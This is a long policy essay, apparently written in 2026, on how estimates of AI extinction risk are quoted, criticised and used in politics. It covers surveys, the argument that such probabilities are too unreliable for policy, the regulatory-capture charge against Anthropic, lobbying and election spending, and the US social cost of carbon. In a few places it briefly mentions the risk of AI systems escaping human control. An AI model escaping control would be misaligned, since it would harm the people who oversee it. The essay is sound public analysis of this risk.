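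The Axios article was about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His resignation post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The figure appeared in the headlines of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which passed on a BBC report. Both headlines made clear that this was one researcher's view. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Hubinger had also judged current models to be low-risk, which neither headline mentioned.

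The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, but gave no number. According to Axios, he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. The headline about human extinction left out these conditions and the difference between most people dying and everyone dying.

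Later that month, Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026) presented an online petition as a poll. Visitors read that an Anthropic researcher considered the danger of AI killing everyone "frighteningly real", then said whether this made them more worried. The page listed 122 "signers". A campaign could truthfully report the share who said yes, but the figure would mean very little because the question itself encouraged worry.

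Both sides can also choose whom to cite. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published by If Anyone Builds It as part of the campaign for a book on extinction risk, collects warnings from leading scientists. Such a list is good evidence that some serious people are worried, but not of how many. The estimates in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun). Answers also vary with the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the discussion at a Harvard event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had adapted their question from the one that gave AI Impacts a median of 5%, and they attribute much of the gap to who chose to attend.

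People who want to reassure the public also favour a particular survey figure. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", reports that only 3% named existential risk. By April 2026 this had become a stronger claim in the title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

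The survey cannot support that headline. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction but worries more about criminals using AI would not be among the 3%. Malicious use was the most common answer, but only 11% of respondents gave it, and that does not mean the other 89% were unconcerned about it. A further 4% named alignment and control, which many people would count as a worry about extinction. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Tech Brew (2025) noted that the survey dates from the summer of 2024, before AI models that reason at length. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, so anyone who rejects the AI Impacts surveys for their low response rates has even more reason to reject this one.

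Both sides can also use changes between surveys to support their case. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. A sceptic could call this a retreat, although the median estimate stayed at 5%. Over the same period, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which a campaigner could call an admission that the sceptics had been wrong.

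Corrections can have a similar effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the post that led the institute to correct its LEAP report, also brought up the institute's older public survey, in which the wording had drastically changed the median estimate of extinction. Both criticisms were fair, but a body that expects every correction to bring up its old mistakes has a reason to make fewer corrections, and an official body would face far more hostile readers.

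### The argument that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers themselves, not just to how they are quoted. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject. A probability does not justify anything by itself. Forecasters can defend one by pointing to similar past events, a trusted theory, or their own record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three defences fail for extinction by AI.

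**There are no similar past events.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have looked to animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether people can control a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, since no two events are exactly alike. One reply is that analysts can divide an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents, as Rasmussen's team did with some success for reactor meltdowns. But the team had failure records for pumps and valves, while comparable records for AI have only begun to accumulate, mostly inside companies.

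There is no accepted theory for estimating AI risk. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They use data from nuclear tests to judge how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, which no physical law describes. The lack of a theory is hard to dispute, and defenders of forecasting mostly reply that governments also lack a good theory of war but still have to judge how likely a war is.

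**There is no record of calibration.** Forecasters who are good at predicting elections may still be bad at judging very small risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their scores would not reveal it. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, reporting *r* when the truth is *p* adds (*r* − *p*)² to the expected penalty. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average extra penalty is

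$$\int_0^{0.01} (0.01 - p)^2 \, dp = \frac{0.01^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Luck affects scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

The number is so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters answer different questions, so one may simply get luckier questions. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 5%. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The difficulty is finding 300 rare events similar enough to extinction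 by AI for the results to be relevant, again because similar past events are lacking.

Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of these forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that AI surpassing people would lead to an extremely bad outcome. This shows that people worried about AI can judge the technology soundly, but one year of test scores is weak evidence about extinction.

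Narayanan and Kapoor add that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also argue that overestimating is safer under some scoring rules, which heavily penalize forecasters for giving too low a probability to something that then happens. This argument does not apply to extinction itself, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. In a footnote they say that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, which is not a reason to think the true figure is low.

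In an essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would, as they claim, probably increase it. He argued that policies should also work if the risk is high.

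Grace replies, more practically, that every decision to hurry or delay a technology rests on a guess about the future, stated or not. She does not think governments should act on the exact figures. She thinks the surveys mainly disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should ignore such surveys altogether.

### Telling the principle from the tactic

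Someone who objects to these numbers on principle should object to low ones as well. Narayanan and Kapoor largely do, writing that people should not take any of the tournament's estimates too seriously, including the superforecasters' 0.38%. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* but praise it for being "admirably blunt". The statement gives no probability and calls for making the risk a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

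They are not entirely consistent, since they too have found a number useful for explaining what they meant. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

The objection becomes a tactic when someone applies it only to unwelcome figures. Intelligibberish faulted AI Impacts for steering researchers towards extreme answers, yet took its own headline from a question that did not measure probability. A campaigner does the same by dismissing the superforecasters as ignorant of AI while quoting a 5% figure that came partly from people who could not remember thinking about the subject. A government could do it on a larger scale by calling an official catastrophe estimate unscientific while basing its budget on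 equally speculative forecasts of economic growth from AI.

An official body could partly answer the principled objection by publishing an event tree with a reason for each probability. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence so that officials can judge whether the justification is good enough, and a poll of the body's members would not provide that explanation.

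### Whether extinction figures distract from present harms

Many researchers who study discrimination, privacy and labour rights object to extinction figures even when people quote them accurately. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited researchers from the main conferences on AI ethics. A larger sample from the same six venues would not resolve her objection, because it concerns who gets to define the field's concerns.

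The survey offers little evidence that worry about extinction crowds out researchers' other worries. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different news headlines about AI to 10,800 participants in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and people remained more concerned about immediate harms throughout. This is the best public-opinion evidence against the objection that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, but it does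 not rule out a slower effect from years of such headlines. In September 2026, Axios observed that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

Money and official time spent on one subject are not available for another, but Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading headlines, not what funders or legislators did. Van Erven and the other critics in Scientific American gave no figures to show that money had moved away from work on present harms. To test their claim, researchers could compare grants for that work before and after extinction became prominent in 2023. They would also need to estimate how much those grants would have grown anyway, since public interest in every kind of AI rose sharply that year.

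## The charge that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the leading companies

Some critics of extinction figures worry about which problems they push aside. Others ask who profits from them. They argue that leading AI companies warn of catastrophe because the warnings will bring rules that hurt their competitors. The argument has five steps:

1. Warnings of catastrophe lead governments to regulate AI.
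2. Regulation has fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and reports, which a company must pay whatever its size.
3. Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue.
4. Incumbents, the companies already leading the market, therefore gain from the warnings.
5. The warnings are therefore suspect.

Anyone who accepts all five steps has a reason to distrust a high official estimate before reading it.

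### The economics behind the charge

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. An industry may want subsidies or fixed prices, but it may also want the state to keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine. For a company that sells a closed AI model, the closest such substitute is an open-weight model, which people can run without paying that company.

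Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how two groups can support the same regulation for different reasons. Baptists in the American South backed laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they removed legal competition on those days. The two groups did not have to conspire, and the Baptists were sincere. When the analogy is applied to AI, the researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers.

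Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year in paperwork. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would pay 10%, which may be more than its profit.

The large company is still $5 million worse off unless the law also brings it new business. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in new sales to break even, which is half the start-up's total sales. This assumes the law requires only paperwork. A rule that delayed the large company's next model and lost it 1% of its revenue would cost it $500 million, a hundred times the cost of the paperwork. An incumbent that wanted to use regulation against its rivals would therefore prefer rules that are tedious to follow but never stop it from releasing anything.

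### Who has made the charge

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied the next month in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Yandle's terms to cast the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who wanted a government-protected cartel. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

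The best-known version of this charge came from David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, who wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

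Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his argument that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and that Anthropic had supported a state law only because Congress was slow. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that he acknowledged that his firm has invested in the company.

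Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes his exchange with Amodei. Sacks warned that a regulator would make AI models queue for approval, like drivers at a Department of Motor Vehicles, while China carried on without such a regulator. Amodei replied that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on the rules. He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

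That reply can be checked against the laws themselves.

### Whether the laws burden small companies more

The full duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with less revenue that train such a model have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, the most expensive requirement in any of the three laws, only for large frontier developers.

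The start-up in the example above would therefore pay nothing, so the third step of the argument fails for the companies Sacks said he was defending. He also made the charge before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the law could not yet have damaged anyone, though he may have had other state bills in mind. Most start-ups that use AI build on someone else's model, which makes them customers of companies like Anthropic rather than rivals.

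The third step holds better for companies just above the threshold. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on the hypothetical $5 million of paperwork. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the same paperwork would take less than 0.01% of its revenue. A company in third or tenth place might reasonably resent this, though 1% of revenue is unlikely to ruin it. Legislators could also lower the threshold later.

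Open-weight developers have the strongest complaint. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Quartz (2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The exemptions would not cover a small developer with a highly capable model, and a developer that gives its model away has little revenue to pay for tests. Distillation lets rivals cheaply copy what Anthropic spent heavily to build. These proposals would hold back a substitute in the way Stigler described.

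Amodei's proposals might also be right. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it for free does not make it safer, and its developer cannot recall it afterward. Anthropic's commercial interest and the safety argument both support the proposals, so we cannot tell from the proposals alone which one motivated Amodei.

Kahn grants that large companies find compliance easier but thinks critics exaggerate this advantage, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation eliminates competition, but opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many AI companies could survive.

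### What the companies lobbied for

If the fourth step were right, leading companies would generally welcome safety bills. Most have resisted them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Altman had also changed his mind about licences, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous.

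Anthropic opposed a federal plan to block state AI laws for ten years. In July 2024 it demanded large changes to SB 1047, including narrower powers for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it counts the company among the bill's opponents.

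In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments should ultimately have a way to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, and both would override the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft was weaker in several ways:

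- Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standards.
- To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
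- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever did. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the draft. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and said in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that he thought the company had probably put its business interests first.

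Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse, since the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model in June. But whatever its motive, the draft counts against Sacks's version of the charge. Self-certified evaluators would be cheap for every company, including small ones, and a single federal law would replace the state laws that Sacks complained about. Like the rules an incumbent would prefer in the earlier example, the draft would involve some paperwork and little risk of a blocked release. This is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from regulation than that it wanted to burden its rivals.

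In October Anthropic also filed an S-1, the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Lansing quotes its warning to investors that the rules Anthropic supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so this warning carries more weight than a post on social media. But companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in this part of an S-1, and they don't have to add that a rule might also help them.

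### What the industry spent on elections

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules in place of state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by crypto companies' groups at $170 million, about twice as much.

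Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had contributed $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July, bringing its share of the total to at most about 40%. It barred the group from using either gift to influence elections, but a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the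 network $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

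This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading companies as a group want regulation. OpenAI's president was paying to elect opponents of strict rules while Anthropic was paying to promote safeguards, so the fourth step applies to at most one incumbent.

### What a motive can show

The fifth step is the weakest, because someone who profits from a claim may still be right. For example, a company that sells fire alarms may be right about the risk of fire.

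A motive does affect how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose that a company with no commercial interest would warn of catastrophe with a probability of 90% if the risk were serious and 30% if it were not. By Bayes' rule, its warning should multiply the odds that the risk is serious by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

If a company stands to profit so much from regulation that it would give the warning 90% of the time whether the danger was large or small, its warning should multiply the odds of a large danger by 0.9/0.9 = 1, leaving them unchanged. A reader should then ignore the warning and look at other evidence. The warning would count against the risk only if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was small, and the incumbents argument gives no reason to think so.

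By the same reasoning, if a company would lose money from strict rules, people should discount its claims that its models are safe and take its warnings more seriously. The lobbying record suggests that most leading companies fit this description better than they fit Sacks's account.

Much of the other evidence comes from people with nothing to gain from the leading companies' success. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Some campaigners want to halt the most advanced AI, which would destroy the business that the warnings supposedly protect.

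The sincerity of those who warn of AI catastrophe rebuts the claim that companies invented the fear, but companies can still profit from rules that sincere people demand. In Bruce Yandle's account of regulation, bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds. Legislators should check whether a bill would benefit companies in this way, and examine its exemptions in particular. Whether companies profit has no bearing on whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

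### What evidence would confirm the charge

Proof of the charge would have to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence of intent and of effect. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- internal documents in which executives chose to warn of catastrophe because the resulting rules would hurt competitors;
- private estimates of the risk that were much *lower* than the public ones, the reverse of what researchers found at Exxon;
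- lobbying to lower the size thresholds or remove the exemptions for small developers;
- market data showing that small developers closed or sold themselves after a law took effect, for reasons connected with its cost, while the leaders' share grew.

No evidence of such intent is public, and the closest thing to it is hearsay. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Even a recording of the remark would show enormous ambition, but not that the warnings were a way to achieve it.

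Researchers can start collecting the market data now that SB 53 has been in force for most of a year. They will have trouble separating the law's effect from the effect of computing costs, which favour large companies under any rules.

### The opposite charge, that companies understate the risk

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

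*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's more specific complaints. Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. In February it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The center says the company also lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anyone can check the first two complaints by comparing published commitments and documents, and the leaked draft gives the third some support.

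The signatories seldom agree about AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens human survival. They could all accept the phrase "lobbied for self-serving regulation" because it does not specify whether the regulation was too strict or too weak. Their names are good evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not of how likely a catastrophe is, because the statement contains no claim about that.

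The S-1 is a better test of whether the company plays down the danger. In it, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions this only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. He concludes that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". A company that used extinction mainly to advertise the power of its products would presumably have given it more space in the document that investors read most closely.

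Critics accuse Anthropic both of exaggerating the risk to frighten legislators and of minimising it to please investors. These accusations could both be true, since they concern different audiences. Each is a reason for a panel to examine the company's test results rather than rely on its public statements.

### Critics' investments and donors' money

People who accuse Anthropic of self-interest have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Ng runs a fund that creates new AI companies. When LeCun made the charge in 2023, he worked for Meta, which was then releasing its best models openly. Thomas Wolf, who signed the November statement, co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. A motive is not enough to discredit either the warnings or these criticisms.

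Another charge concerns philanthropy. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked what he called an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using California to make law for the whole country. Two years earlier Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of a programme that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and the foundation's chief donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics could therefore link an investor in a leading AI company to the staff who advise legislators on AI.

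Each of those connections is real, but together they do not show that anyone gave dishonest advice. Philanthropic money probably influences research through selection, as Weatherall and colleagues found industry money does. A foundation worried about extinction will fund researchers who already share that worry, and they will then publish more, train more students and look more like the mainstream of their field. All of them may be sincere, but a panel that recruited from the field in proportion to publications could still end up with more worried members than it would have had without the money.

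Unlike a cigarette maker, a foundation does not usually gain or lose money when people change their minds about a risk. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic complicates this, because strict rules could raise or lower the stake's value.

### How opponents would use these charges against a panel

Someone who disliked an official estimate, high or low, could make one of these charges against almost any of the experts who produced it.

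| Panel member's background | Accusation if the estimate is high | Accusation if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for a leading AI company | Wants rules that keep out newcomers | Is shielding a former employer from rules |
| Invests in start-ups or open-weight developers | Is exaggerating what AI can do, to attract buyers | Is protecting an investment |
| Has had grants from a safety foundation | Is paid to find danger | Serves donors who own shares in AI companies |
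| Has no ties to companies or foundations | Has never seen the most capable systems | Has never seen the most capable systems |

Bengio, who chairs one official assessment and co-chairs the other, would be an obvious target of this charge. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI, with money from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round. An opponent could present this as proof that Bengio works for a leading AI company, although he has publicly told people to leave such companies.

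The accusation that an estimate serves the leading companies gives the public no information about the estimate if it could be made whatever the number was. It would mean more if critics had predicted beforehand, for instance, that panel members with company ties would give higher estimates than the rest. Others could test that prediction if the panel published each member's estimate. A gap would still not prove bias, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to seek jobs and grants in AI safety.

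Governments could not avoid the problem by appointing only people none of the charges applied to. Many computer science professors have taken money from technology companies, and many of the other experts on catastrophic risk have received philanthropic grants. The few people left would know the least about the systems whose danger they had to estimate.

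## How governments discard, replace or abandon an official number

A panel might lose its influence when the government changes, even if it can answer every accusation against its members. Something similar has happened to the social cost of carbon, the US government's dollar value for the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Over 15 years, successive administrations published it, cut it by about 85%, restored it, nearly quadrupled it and abolished it.

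### What the number was for

In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the Department of Transportation had assigned no value to reducing carbon dioxide emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration then set up a working group of government agencies to agree on a figure. The group ran three economic models that convert emissions into warming and warming into damage, such as floods, illness and lost harvests, and averaged the results (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, *Technical Support Document*, 2021).

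Agencies used the number to decide whether a regulation was worth its cost. Suppose a rule would prevent 10 million tonnes of emissions and cost companies $400 million. At $51 a tonne, the benefit is $510 million and the rule passes. At $7, the benefit is $70 million and the rule fails. At $190, it is $1.9 billion, and the agency could justify a much stricter rule.

### Discounting

Much of the damage from a tonne emitted today will happen decades or centuries from now. Economists convert future damage into today's money with a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse. If *D* is the damage, *r* the yearly rate and *t* the number of years, the value today is

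$$\frac{D}{(1+r)^t}$$

At a discount rate of 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $138 today. At 3% it is worth $52, and at 7% about $1. An official who raises the rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of damage a century away by about 99%, without disputing that the damage will happen.

People can reasonably disagree about the discount rate. A rate of 7% roughly reflects what private investments earn, so using it tests whether the money would do more good invested elsewhere. Lower rates reflect the interest that people accept when they put off spending. The working group thought these lower rates were right for harm to later generations. In Quartz's *The US government won't put a new price on carbon*, the economist Peter Howard called 7% "an extreme outlier" for this purpose.

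### From $51 to $7, to $190, to nothing

President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017. His officials kept its models but counted only damage inside the United States. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that this cut the value of a tonne emitted in 2020 from $50 to $7 at the same 3% discount rate. Officials also began using a 7% rate. The EPA's 2019 power plant rule put the value at $8 at 3% and $1 at 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

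Trump's officials could say that they were following White House guidance from 2003, which told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% and to concentrate on domestic effects. The Obama administration had departed from this guidance, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric* points out. Defenders of the global figure reply that damage abroad also hurts Americans, for example through trade and migration, and that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them.

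President Biden re-established the group on his first day in office. Within weeks it brought back Obama's figure, adjusted only for inflation. In 2023 the EPA published estimates based on newer models and lower discount rates.

| Government | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 3% | $7 |
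| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, second term | None | None | No official value |

The $7 is in 2018 dollars and the other values are in 2020 dollars.

Critics accused the EPA of hiding why its estimate had risen. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) noted that the agency expected less than a third of the future emissions the working group had assumed, yet the estimate for 2050 had risen from $85 to $310. The article complained that the EPA had not shown how much each change in method contributed.

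That is a fair complaint, but the published values can be used to estimate roughly how much of the increase came from the lower discount rate. The working group's figure at a 2.5% rate was $76. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives the EPA's figure as $120 at the same rate and $190 at 2%. Going from 3% to 2.5% multiplied the old figure by about 1.5, newer science and economics multiplied it by 1.6, and going from 2.5% to 2% multiplied it by another 1.6. Together, the two rate changes account for a factor of about 2.4. This is approximate because the EPA's rates also fall over time. By comparison, switching between the EPA's three models of climate damage changed its value for 2020 by less than a fifth.

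Trump disbanded the group again on 20 January 2025. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that the government no longer had a uniform estimate. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) said that agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, because the uncertainties were too great. The uncertainties he listed ranged from the choice of discount rate to whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Friedman reported in the New York Times that Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the number, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

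An economist who worked on the Biden estimates supports some of Clark's argument. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, the economist writes that the models can produce "virtually any number" if one reasonable assumption replaces another. The economist notes that Britain gave up this kind of estimate in 2009, partly because of the uncertainty, and now values emissions cuts by the cost of meeting its climate targets. But the economist also writes that "Unquantifiable does not mean small" and rejects the Trump administration's use of the argument.

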